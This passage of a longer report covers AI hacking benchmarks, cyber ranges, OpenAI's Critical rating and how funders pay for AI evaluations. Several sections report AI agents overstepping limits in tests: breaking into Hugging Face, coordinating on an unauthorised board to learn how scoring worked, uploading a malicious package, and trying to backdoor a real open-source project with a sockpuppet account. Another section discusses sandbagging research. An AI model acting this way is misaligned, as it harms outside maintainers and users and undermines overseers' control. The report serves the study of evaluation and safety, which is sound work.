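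These tests helped settle an argument about Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced the model as a leap in hacking ability, but sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Many of the benchmarks in the original comparison were close to saturated, but ExploitBench and ExploitGym were still hard enough to show the gap between the two models.

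Saturation was only part of the explanation. Some early comparisons also used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much each problem contributed, and its 90% ranges for the two models overlap (3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5). The evidence that Mythos Preview was better at building exploits is strong, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

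By September, ExploitBench was saturated too. The table compares two OpenAI models on ExploitBench and other tests, using figures from OpenAI and noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| OpenAI's version with flaws from June to August 2026 | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-bench Pro (finding flaws in browser software) | 79.1% | 85.4% |
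| SRE-Bench (analysing programs without their source code) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| FrontierCyber (attacking real software and hardware) | 15% | 38% |
| CyScenarioBench (long attacks with many steps) | 27% | 59% |

OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated Astra's perfect score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used another published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On this version, Astra scored more than three times as high as Sol, a difference that the original test had largely hidden.

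The drop from 100% to 39% doesn't measure contamination, though. The original test gives full marks if any of five attempts succeeds, and partial marks for partial progress. OpenAI describes the results on the newer flaws as rates of complete success, a stricter standard.

ExploitGym is also closer to saturation than it appears from Astra's score of 42.4%. Its makers told Epoch AI that only about 60% to 70% of the flaws can lead to full control. If that holds for the slightly smaller version OpenAI ran, Astra achieved roughly two-thirds of the highest possible score.

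Comparisons between companies are harder to find. The security company Irregular, which developed CyScenarioBench, told Epoch AI that different developers' results on it are comparable. Claude Mythos 5 scored 36.7% in June, and Astra scored 59% in September.

Tests of how well AI finds software flaws are in a worse state. In June, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it looked at flaws reported by 21 notable organisations. Reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview.

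Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the companies were searching much harder than before. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited software library that other AI tools had reportedly already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Counts of real discoveries show that AI is useful to defenders, but they measure how much better one model is than another only if both get the same budget and software.

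### Simulated networks

After exploiting a first computer, an intruder still has to get from there to their target, and capture-the-flag puzzles leave out most of the steps involved. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the institute also found the puzzles too simple and unrealistic, with too little of the monitoring that real attackers face. The institute began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to work out a whole attack by itself.

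One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. UK AISI estimates that a professional would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. In its first tests at the institute, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

UK AISI's hardest range is Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a network with stronger security than earlier ranges and, unlike them, no deliberately planted way in. A failure could therefore have meant that no way in existed, which makes a success much more impressive.

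| Date of result (2026) | Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Spring | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| By June | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

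Three successes in ten attempts is practically the same result as two. Twelve successes in twelve attempts is more informative, because a model with a 78% success rate would do that only about 5% of the time (0.78¹²).

The institute spent five months building Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Zero Energy can still help rule out this level of ability in weaker models, since Sol failed, but success rates no longer distinguish the two best models.

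The result is also weaker evidence about real companies than it seems. UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to respond to an attack, and one standard Windows defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small and didn't use the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

On the other hand, some real networks are less secure than the test network. The deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, agreed but warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also quotes the official as saying that the test offers no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

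### How OpenAI reached its Critical rating

OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cyber rating, Critical, in November 2026, two months after giving GPT-6 Astra the same rating. To qualify, a model must be able to exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High, because it couldn't carry out complete attacks on such targets by itself.

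OpenAI's old capture-the-flag test was saturated by the time of GPT-6 Astra, so the company retired it and used the newer benchmarks and trials on real software. The trials are the most direct published evidence for the rating. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's core, along with ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas.

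Astra broke through the browser's defences after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also turned an unknown flaw in the operating system into a working exploit within 12 hours.

Irregular's outside tests were less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, including attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but none of the seven in the hardest category. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but was unable to attack fully hardened targets successfully.

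The two sets of results could differ because of the targets, the time allowed or the number of agents. OpenAI's trials show that Astra could break into at least two well-protected products, while Irregular's suggest that it couldn't do this consistently. The word "many" in the threshold is open to interpretation. Choosing the higher rating was still sensible, since underestimating such a model could do far more damage than adding unnecessary safeguards.

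GPT-6.2 Astra kept the rating after new tests. Mowshowitz writes that Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, while UK AISI placed the new model among the strongest at hacking. The Zero Energy report, published in December, adds evidence on the second condition. The models were given only a goal and devised the attack themselves, although the target was a simulation.

Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI may need a fifth level of risk, above Critical. Critical is the top of the scale, so the next model can't cross a new threshold for hacking ability, even if it is far more dangerous than this one.

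### Tests that reached real systems

Realistic tests need capable models, working attack tools and, often, internet access. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored rather than stealing the answers.

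The incident also led OpenAI to pause some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions in these four cases.

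UK AISI's incident was different because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes a July test in which a Mythos 5 agent was supposed to attack a simulated network. The agent found an unrelated software project online, mistook it for a route into the simulation, and spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code accepted. It also used a second account to vouch for the code. A bystander noticed and warned the maintainer, who rejected the change.

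UK AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, but no evidence of real harm. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One Mythos agent accounted for most of them, and the two models may not have faced the same conditions, so the figures can't show which model is more likely to take unauthorised actions.

In October the institute published experiments on why the agent had behaved this way. Researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work up to the attack and let it continue. In some versions, they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the edits did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often agreed that an attack would be harmful, but in its reasoning during the task it tended to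 conclude that the target was simulated after all.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% applies only to replays from one point in the transcript, after the agent had already gone badly off course, so it doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would start such an attack in an ordinary test.

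### Isolating the test

Telling a model that it is in a simulation doesn't make the test safe, and may make matters worse by giving the model a reason to dismiss signs that a target is real. The replays suggest that correcting the instructions may not help either. Testers need to try to reach the outside world from inside the environment before they let a model in, and check again whenever they change the set-up. They also need to watch long runs as they happen, since in the British case a stranger spotted the malicious code.

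Training a model to respect boundaries could provide a second layer of protection, but tests of this have had conflicting results. OpenAI turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a simulated test of whether agents would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. But Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the same model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated software projects.

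The scenarios differed, so both results can be right. But a developer with only OpenAI's test might have trusted Astra with internet access. OpenAI warned in its report that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

Disconnecting the test from the internet completely, as the current version of ExploitGym does, is safer but less realistic, because real attackers can look things up and download tools. A model that fails offline might succeed online, so failure is weaker evidence that the model isn't dangerous. Testers could make the test somewhat more realistic by copying useful documents and tools into the sealed environment, though they would have to guess what a model might need.

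UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, but the set-up still contained a mistake. In a statement quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the institute said the mistake gave models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended, although they had no passwords. No outside system was at risk this time, but the models skipped part of the attack that the range was supposed to test. The institute plans to separate parts of the network more strongly and run the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

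## Philanthropic calls for proposals and the tests they paid for

Open Philanthropy funded both LAB-Bench and Cybench. In November 2023 it published a call for proposals, inviting people to apply for money for benchmarks of AI agents. It ran a broader call in early 2025, before it changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

### The 2023 call

Ajeya Cotra, who ran the programme, announced the benchmark call and a smaller companion call in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (2023). Some experts expected AI to outperform professionals at almost everything within decades, while others expected it to run into fundamental limits, and Cotra wanted evidence that both groups would accept. Open Philanthropy expected to pay $300,000 to $3 million per project over six months to two years, including the cost of running the models. Companies could also apply for money tied to a specific project. There was no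 deadline, according to the slides for an introductory webinar, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*.

Each project had to produce a set of tasks for agents and the results of at least one agent on them. Open Philanthropy ruled out several neighbouring kinds of work:

- It wouldn't pay people mainly to build better agents, though it accepted that some projects would improve agents a little while getting a fair result from them.
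- It excluded question sets for plain chatbots, because these don't show how well an agent pursues a goal over many steps.
- It excluded tests of whether users can trick a model into harmful behaviour. It wanted to know how well agents do a job when they don't refuse.
- Tests of a model's values or fairness were out, as were useful applications such as translation tools.

The companion call covered randomised trials and expert forecasts. Open Philanthropy warned that it was more likely to reject these proposals than those for the benchmark call, because they would vary more in how well they served its priorities. It closed the companion call in May 2024 after making $2 million in grants, including one for a panel of experts to forecast AI's abilities and economic effects. It closed the benchmark call that July after making $25 million in grants.

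Benchmarks received more than twelve times as much funding as trials and forecasts. In hindsight that looks lopsided, at least for biology, where the exam questions quickly stopped being useful and the trials that might have replaced them were too small to settle much. In 2025 Open Philanthropy did invite studies of how much AI helps novices.

METR, then called ARC Evals, was an obvious candidate because it had already built a set of difficult agent tasks. But Cotra was married to the head of its parent organisation, so she made it ineligible. The call instead referred applicants to METR's example tasks and software. Cotra has since joined METR.

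### From a one-hour form to a grant

The 2025 call was open from early February to 1 April. It offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million to fund harder benchmarks for catastrophic risks, research on evaluation itself, and ways to give outside testers secure access to models.

Applicants started with an expression of interest, a short form that Open Philanthropy thought should take no more than an hour if they already had a plan. It aimed to reply within three weeks. Those who got through usually wrote a full proposal, which it expected to take two to six hours, and waited up to three more weeks to hear whether it would investigate the grant. A staff member then worked with the applicant on the plan and the budget. Most applicants rejected at the first stage got no feedback.

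A two-stage application process saves applicants work. If 100 teams apply and 20 reach the second stage, they spend about 180 hours in total, assuming about one hour for each initial application and four for each full proposal. They would spend 400 hours if every team had to write a full proposal.

The drawback is that reviewers have to judge an idea from an hour's writing. This probably favours people with a finished plan and a known record, though an expert in weapons or hacking who has never built an AI test may have more to contribute. That expert may need advice to turn an idea into a good proposal, but the process offers advice only to applicants who have already passed this stage. However, discussing the budget suits projects with unpredictable costs, such as those that need rare specialists, better than a fixed price would.

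The call's minimum grant excluded some cheap and useful work. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy gave $37,000 outside the call for a study of how groups of experts do on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*. A model that beats individual experts on that test may still do worse than a few specialists working together. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* records a $70,000 grant the same month for a tournament to find out how mathematicians do on FrontierMath. Both grants were smaller than the call's minimum, but either could make an existing score much easier to interpret.

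### Where the money went

Good Ventures funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants and publishes short records of them. Its *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* records the largest traceable award from the 2023 call. The table lists 15 awards. The information on one comes from Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark*, which copies an entry in the funder's database.

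| Recipient | Amount | Subject of the test | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | $2,946,250 | Biology research | Good Ventures |
| Stanford University (Percy Liang) | $2,937,000 | Hacking | Good Ventures |
| New York University | $2,077,350 | Hacking | Good Ventures |
| University of Maryland | $1,721,079 | Hacking | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | Judging, repeating and conducting research | Good Ventures |
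| Algorithmic Research Group | $1,052,500 | Speeding up AI research | Good Ventures |
| Princeton University (Karthik Narasimhan) | $1,045,620 | Software engineering | Good Ventures |
| Stanford University (Tatsunori Hashimoto) | $880,000 | Ideas for machine-learning research | Longterm Wiki |
| Princeton University (Arvind Narayanan) | $863,143 | AI research | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Illinois (Daniel Kang) | $800,000 | Hacking | Good Ventures |
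| Boston University | $756,396 | Machine-learning research | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon University (Graham Neubig) | $547,452 | Web-based office work | Good Ventures |
| Cambridge in America | $517,693 | Data science | Good Ventures |
| Straumli | $400,000 | Hacking | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthew Kenney | $397,350 | Speeding up AI research | Open Philanthropy |

These awards total $18.6 million, about three-quarters of the $25 million. University projects received ten of the 15 awards and about two-thirds of the money.

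The 2023 call was for tests that could show whether agents would soon replace people in large professions, cause large-scale destruction or greatly speed up research, especially AI research. Most of the traceable money went to tests of the last two. Hacking tests got $7.9 million, or 43% of the traceable total, and tests of AI research got another $3.9 million. Three projects on software engineering, office work and data science got a total of $2.1 million. In 2025 Open Philanthropy limited its benchmark strand to catastrophic risks, dropping tests of whether agents could replace people in large professions, which had received the least money.

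The Center for Open Science led a team with members from Pennsylvania State, Notre Dame and Old Dominion universities (Wu 2024, *Benchmark*). The team's tasks include deciding whether a scientific claim is true, which is hard to mark automatically unless someone has already established the answer.

### How long the tests lasted

FutureHouse released LAB-Bench four months after its award date. Government testers soon used it and Cybench on new models, which is unusually fast adoption for academic benchmarks. Open Philanthropy said testers had also privately used other tasks from its grantees.

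The tests also went out of date quickly. By February 2025, seven months after LAB-Bench came out, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten people in two of its five categories. Cybench stayed difficult for longer, but by 2026 models were scoring 100% on it. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy had described Cybench as a test of an early step towards catastrophic hacking, because it didn't directly test whether a model could discover the most valuable unknown flaws.

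If LAB-Bench was informative for about a year, it cost its funder roughly $245,000 per useful month. That is an upper estimate, because the grant covered two years of work on biology benchmarks, and parts of LAB-Bench stayed hard for models after others became easy.

A test can also affect a decision after models start doing well on it. Anthropic based its decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards partly on LAB-Bench, though it might have made the same decision from the other tests alone.

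### The 2025 awards

Less information is public about the 2025 call. Its page, which Coefficient Giving still hosts, gives no total for the grants, unlike the 2023 page. Two awards, totaling $5.3 million, are identified as coming from the call.

The larger grant gives $3.39 million to Dawn Song's group at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*, to build a test of the whole sequence of a cyberattack. Earlier benchmarks mostly tested the parts separately. Open Philanthropy made the award in June 2025, at most five months after the call opened, but the project runs for three years. UK AISI built its hardest cyber range in five months, and a model solved it within the year. Unless the Berkeley group releases tests along the way and keeps making them harder, it could easily finish with a test that models were able to pass long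 before.

The other award, reported in Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Robust AI benchmarks*, gives Hashimoto's group $1.92 million over two years to find measurements that are less affected by factors such as style and scale. Style can matter a great deal when a person or another model grades the answers, because a long, confident and well-formatted answer may score higher than a short one that is just as correct.

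Open Philanthropy made larger grants outside the call. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* lists $10 million over three years for Canary, a project at the RAND research institute to develop evaluation methods and test models for dangerous abilities. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists another $10.9 million for secure ways to test other people's models. Neither entry mentions the call, and both amounts are at least twice its maximum. Together they nearly equal the whole 2023 programme, so the calls account for only part of Open Philanthropy's spending on evaluation.

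Smaller follow-up grants are also sometimes credited to a call that had already closed. In April 2025, Kang received another $265,000 for benchmarks that test AI hacking ability. Good Ventures attributes the grant to the 2023 call, which had closed nine months earlier.

### Research on what scores mean

The Stanford award belongs to the second strand of the 2025 call, the science of evaluation. A week before the deadline, an Open Philanthropy staff member wrote in *Evals projects I’d like to see, and a call to apply* (2025) that many strong benchmark proposals had come in, but plenty of easy, valuable work remained on this strand and on outside access. The staff member compared current testing to "model whispering" because results depend so much on the prompt, the tools and the money spent on each run.

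One aim was to predict a model's abilities from the computing power its developer used to train it. Open Philanthropy pointed to *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, which reduces models' results on many benchmarks to three underlying measures of ability. Each measure rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power:

ability = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

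Every tenfold increase in computing therefore adds the same amount, b. Scores on a particular test can still jump. Suppose, for illustration, that ability starts at −4 and rises by 2 with each tenfold increase, and that the share of tasks a model passes is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability))

| Computing power | Ability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | −4 | 2% |
| 10 times as much | −2 | 12% |
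| 100 times as much | 0 | 50% |
| 1,000 times as much | 2 | 88% |

Someone looking only at the scores might see a sudden breakthrough between the second row and the third, although the underlying ability rose by the same amount each time. This could explain some of the jumps that worried Open Philanthropy in 2023, but researchers still argue over whether some dangerous abilities appear abruptly.

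Past forecasts have underestimated progress. In 2021, professional forecasters expected models to reach 50% on MATH in 2025, but models reached it in mid-2022. UK AISI also underestimated how quickly models would improve on its hardest cyber range. The formula above also leaves out much of what has driven recent progress, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Open Philanthropy asked researchers to extend the formula to cover that.

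Predicting the gains from better scaffolds has proved at least as hard. The evidence in the 2025 call was already mixed. *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* had found that fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, improved GPT-4's results by 26 percentage points, while better agent software made no statistically significant difference. Then METR changed the scaffold for o1-preview and got a significant improvement. More recent results, such as those for Claude Opus 4.6 on AI research and GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, show that the effect can be very large, but testers have no general rule for predicting its size in the next model.

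Without such a rule, nobody can say exactly when a released model needs another test. A developer can repeat its tests every six months, but a free tool published the week after a test might make the model much more capable. The staff post also notes that AI companies are much better than outsiders at drawing out what a model can do. An outside test with a weaker scaffold can therefore miss a danger that the company's engineers would find.

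Other questions concerned how easily someone could distort a result. Researchers can study this with a password-locked model, which they train to perform badly unless the prompt contains a secret password. A second team then tries to recover the full ability without the password. Because the researchers know how well the model performs with the password, they can measure how much of the hidden ability each method recovers. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* found that fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities efficiently.

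That result is encouraging for anyone worried about sandbagging, but the researchers had created the lock themselves. If a model learned during ordinary training to underperform, the behavior might be harder to undo. Distortion can also be accidental. Open Philanthropy cited other work showing that trivial changes to a prompt's formatting can change language models' scores a lot, so a test that uses only one version of each prompt is unreliable.

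Open Philanthropy also hoped that cheap tests could predict the results of expensive ones, so that testers could run the expensive ones only on models that looked worrying. Desai and colleagues' rankings are a reason for caution, since two benchmarks may agree only because they share an answer format. The October 2026 study of transcripts, which Coefficient Giving funded, is more promising. It got useful information about hacking ability from tests that models had already passed, although it badly underestimated the first reasoning models. Testers most need a warning when developers change how models are built, but methods like these seem to work only until then.

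Other philanthropies now pay for similar research. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists a science of evaluation with "construct and predictive validity" among its goals. A test has predictive validity if its scores can be used to predict how a model will behave later, outside the test. Schmidt Sciences argues that companies have weak incentives to pay for such work because its benefits are spread widely and may take years to arrive.

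### Whether harder tests speed up dangerous AI

Cotra expected the 2023 grants to bring forward the arrival of superhuman AI. A good benchmark can show investors that a product is possible, and it lets engineers quickly check whether a change to the model helped. Cotra still thought the grants would do more good than harm. If powerful AI was near, better tests could convince people of it, and governments and developers could tie precautions to the results.

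Before launching the calls, Cotra checked whether others agreed. When several people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic one may take it even if everyone else thinks it a mistake, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. So Cotra sent a summary and a draft to 47 senior people who worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI. Cotra's *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023) reports that 30 replied:

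| Overall view of the plan | People |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Leaning positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the plan, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour. The survey is therefore good evidence that Cotra wasn't acting against the wishes of most of this group, but much weaker evidence that the plan was safe. Cotra chose the group, and 11 of the 30 who replied said their first instinct was to feel torn.

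Some of the doubts appear in the published answers. Oliver Habryka leaned positive but said it depended on what the money bought. He thought small experiments costing less than about $1 million were probably fine, but that a $5 million project to train a leading model on many games would be bad. Jonathan Uesato was confident about tests of general real-world skill, and even more so about tests of dangerous abilities, because the tests of dangerous abilities are less directly useful for making models more capable.

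Nate Soares, who did not know whether the plan was good, worried instead that tests might give people a false sense of security. He thought even accurate tests might not help, because nobody had a workable plan for what to do when a model turned out to be dangerous. He preferred hard limits on AI's abilities, with tests to check that developers respected them.

Open Philanthropy limited the risk by refusing to fund projects mainly about improving agents. The webinar slides suggested that builders could also keep some benchmarks private. But in practice, measuring a skill was hard to separate from improving it. FutureHouse, which got the largest award in the table, aims to build AI systems that can do scientific research. One critic pointed out that Neubig, who got the Carnegie Mellon award, had also co-founded a company that makes an open-source coding agent. People who build agents may well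 be the best at testing them, but they can also use the tests to improve their own agents.

Since 2023 it has become clear that developers train for benchmarks. Brand says it is normal industry practice to build a test and then train models to do better on it, and ARC Prize believes that developers have trained on imitations of its puzzles. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, but Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI had run the test itself and had access to the benchmark. That access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the questions.

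Whether the objection is right depends on what the models learn from this training. If they mostly memorise answers or tricks for one format, the benchmark becomes useless but dangerous AI arrives no sooner. If they learn the skill itself, the score stays meaningful but dangerous AI does arrive sooner. In coding and hacking, models probably do some of both. GPT-5.2 had memorised details of SWE-bench Verified, yet models have also improved greatly on security flaws that became public after their training ended.

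None of this shows how much the funded tests contributed. AI companies had strong commercial reasons to improve coding and research agents anyway, and they can afford to build their own tests. A public benchmark may make more difference to smaller developers, who would otherwise have none. Research on scaffolds raises the same problem. A reader commenting on the 2025 staff post worried that measuring the gains on the newest models would show people how to make those models stronger, and suggested studying an old model instead. The staff member replied that outsiders were unlikely to speed up progress much and could keep their methods private, but that only work on the newest models would show how capable those models might become.

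Soares's objection has proved partly right. Tests have led developers to take precautions, as OpenAI did with Astra, but Anthropic has found its preset thresholds ambiguous and hard to apply. Better tests are less useful if nobody has decided what to do after a bad result.

Private tests of narrow abilities with little commercial value, such as planning a biological attack, probably carry the smallest risk of speeding up AI. The risk is greatest for tests of AI research, because every developer wants a model that is better at it. Open Philanthropy put that ability first on its 2025 list because it could speed up the development of all the others. A test of AI research therefore gives the most useful warning, but it is also the test developers are most tempted to train for, so it is especially important to keep the questions from them.

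## Bounties, government grants, tenders and company money

Open Philanthropy let applicants propose the test they wanted to build, then agreed a budget with them. Other funders pay only for tests that work, or write the specification themselves and look for someone to build the test. The funding arrangement affects who decides what to measure, when the builder gets paid, who loses out if the test fails, and who owns and may publish the result.

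### A bounty for finished tests

In November 2024 the UK AI Security Institute offered a bounty for tests of whether AI agents can do risky things on their own, such as copying themselves across the internet. It also wanted to buy or license scaffolds that improve an agent's results. More people were interested than it expected, so it extended the first deadline by two weeks.

Applicants first submitted a design. If the institute approved it, they got £2,000 for computing and had until 15 March 2025 at the latest to build the test. The institute paid the rest only for finished work that met its criteria. It expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, and more for exceptional ones.

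The builder bears most of the risk. If a task takes 60 hours and pays £9,000 on acceptance, a successful builder earns £150 an hour. With an even chance of acceptance, the average payment is £4,500, or £75 an hour. A sought-after security specialist could easily earn more elsewhere, so a bounty tends to favour people who work fast or care about the problem. The institute reduced the risk by checking designs before anyone built them and giving feedback along the way.

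The payments were also small for the long tasks that testers now need most. For a task that takes a person 32 hours, two human baselines take 64 hours. At $200 an hour, they cost $12,800, which is slightly more than a £9,000 bounty and doesn't include the cost of writing the task. The bounty was better suited to adding many short tasks to a collection, and the institute said it wanted breadth.

The institute doesn't appear to have published the winners or the number of tasks it bought. It has good reason to keep the tasks private, but without a count, other funders can't tell whether the bounty was a cheap way to get good tests.

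### Grants and contracts in Britain

The AI Security Institute opened a more conventional funding scheme in March 2025. According to its *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025), researchers at universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad could apply for £50,000 to £200,000. Applicants could address the institute's published priorities with new evaluations, safeguards or other research.

Applicants first submitted an expression of interest. Those on the shortlist then wrote a full proposal, which a sponsor at the institute helped them improve. The decision at each stage could take 12 weeks, so an applicant might wait more than five months, not counting the time spent on the full proposal. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, that length would more than double before the work began.

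The fund normally paid at the end of a project, after the institute had approved a final report. The institute was willing to consider paying in stages, but only for work already done. Paying only for completed work protects public money, but it favours large institutions over small specialist groups. A university can usually cover a year's salaries while it waits for payment, but a small nonprofit may not be able to.

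Applications closed on 1 August 2025, according to the AI Security Institute (2025). The institute has also joined a much larger pooled fund with the Canadian and Australian governments, philanthropies, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, or about £450,000 each. This money funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend, not on measuring dangerous abilities. The institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

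The British government awarded one evaluation contract worth much more than any Challenge Fund grant could be. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), a notice from the department that includes the institute, records a £5 million award to Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation. The department had first estimated the contract's value at £2.5 million. It received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations, and weighted quality at 70%, price at 20% and social value at 10%.

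A contract lets the AI Security Institute specify the work it needs, and the institute can act quickly by inviting bids from suppliers already on a government list. Bids for a £348,959 contract on AI risks to critical infrastructure closed on 5 December 2025, and work was due to start a month later (AI Security Institute, 2026). But a specialist who has never sold to the government must first get on the list.

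### The European Commission's tender

The European Union's AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a model's risks or restrict its availability. It needs tests to use these powers, and in 2025 it invited outside organisations to bid for the work.

The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the tender's value at €9.08 million. licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a Romanian tender site's copy of the July notice, gives a slightly higher estimate of €9.33 million. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a tender notice named after the law, divides the work into six contracts, or lots:

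1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
2. hacking
3. loss of control over AI
4. harmful manipulation
5. sociotechnical risks, which depend on how people and institutions use AI
6. software and cloud support for testing agents

For each of the five dangers, the contractor has to run workshops with the AI Office to describe how harm could happen and set thresholds. It then builds new tests and fits existing public ones into the same scheme. The Commission can also order uplift studies or red-teaming, in which experts attack a model's safeguards. The contractors also give regular briefings on new models and incidents, so only part of the money pays for building tests.

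In a long contract, ordering some studies on demand lets the Commission ask for something else if models make a test useless after six months, instead of waiting for the contractor to finish the original plan.

An adviser on EU procurement complained in *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* that ordinary consultancies kept winning such contracts because AI safety groups didn't bid. The adviser sells help with bids, so the complaint also promoted the adviser's own services. At least one team of specialists won part of this tender. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announced that FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, would lead the CBRN lot for three years with SecureBio and SaferAI. FAR.AI will also test models as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. The consultancy Technopolis Group, which had helped the AI Office prepare its code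 of practice for general-purpose AI, won the sociotechnical work with several collaborators.

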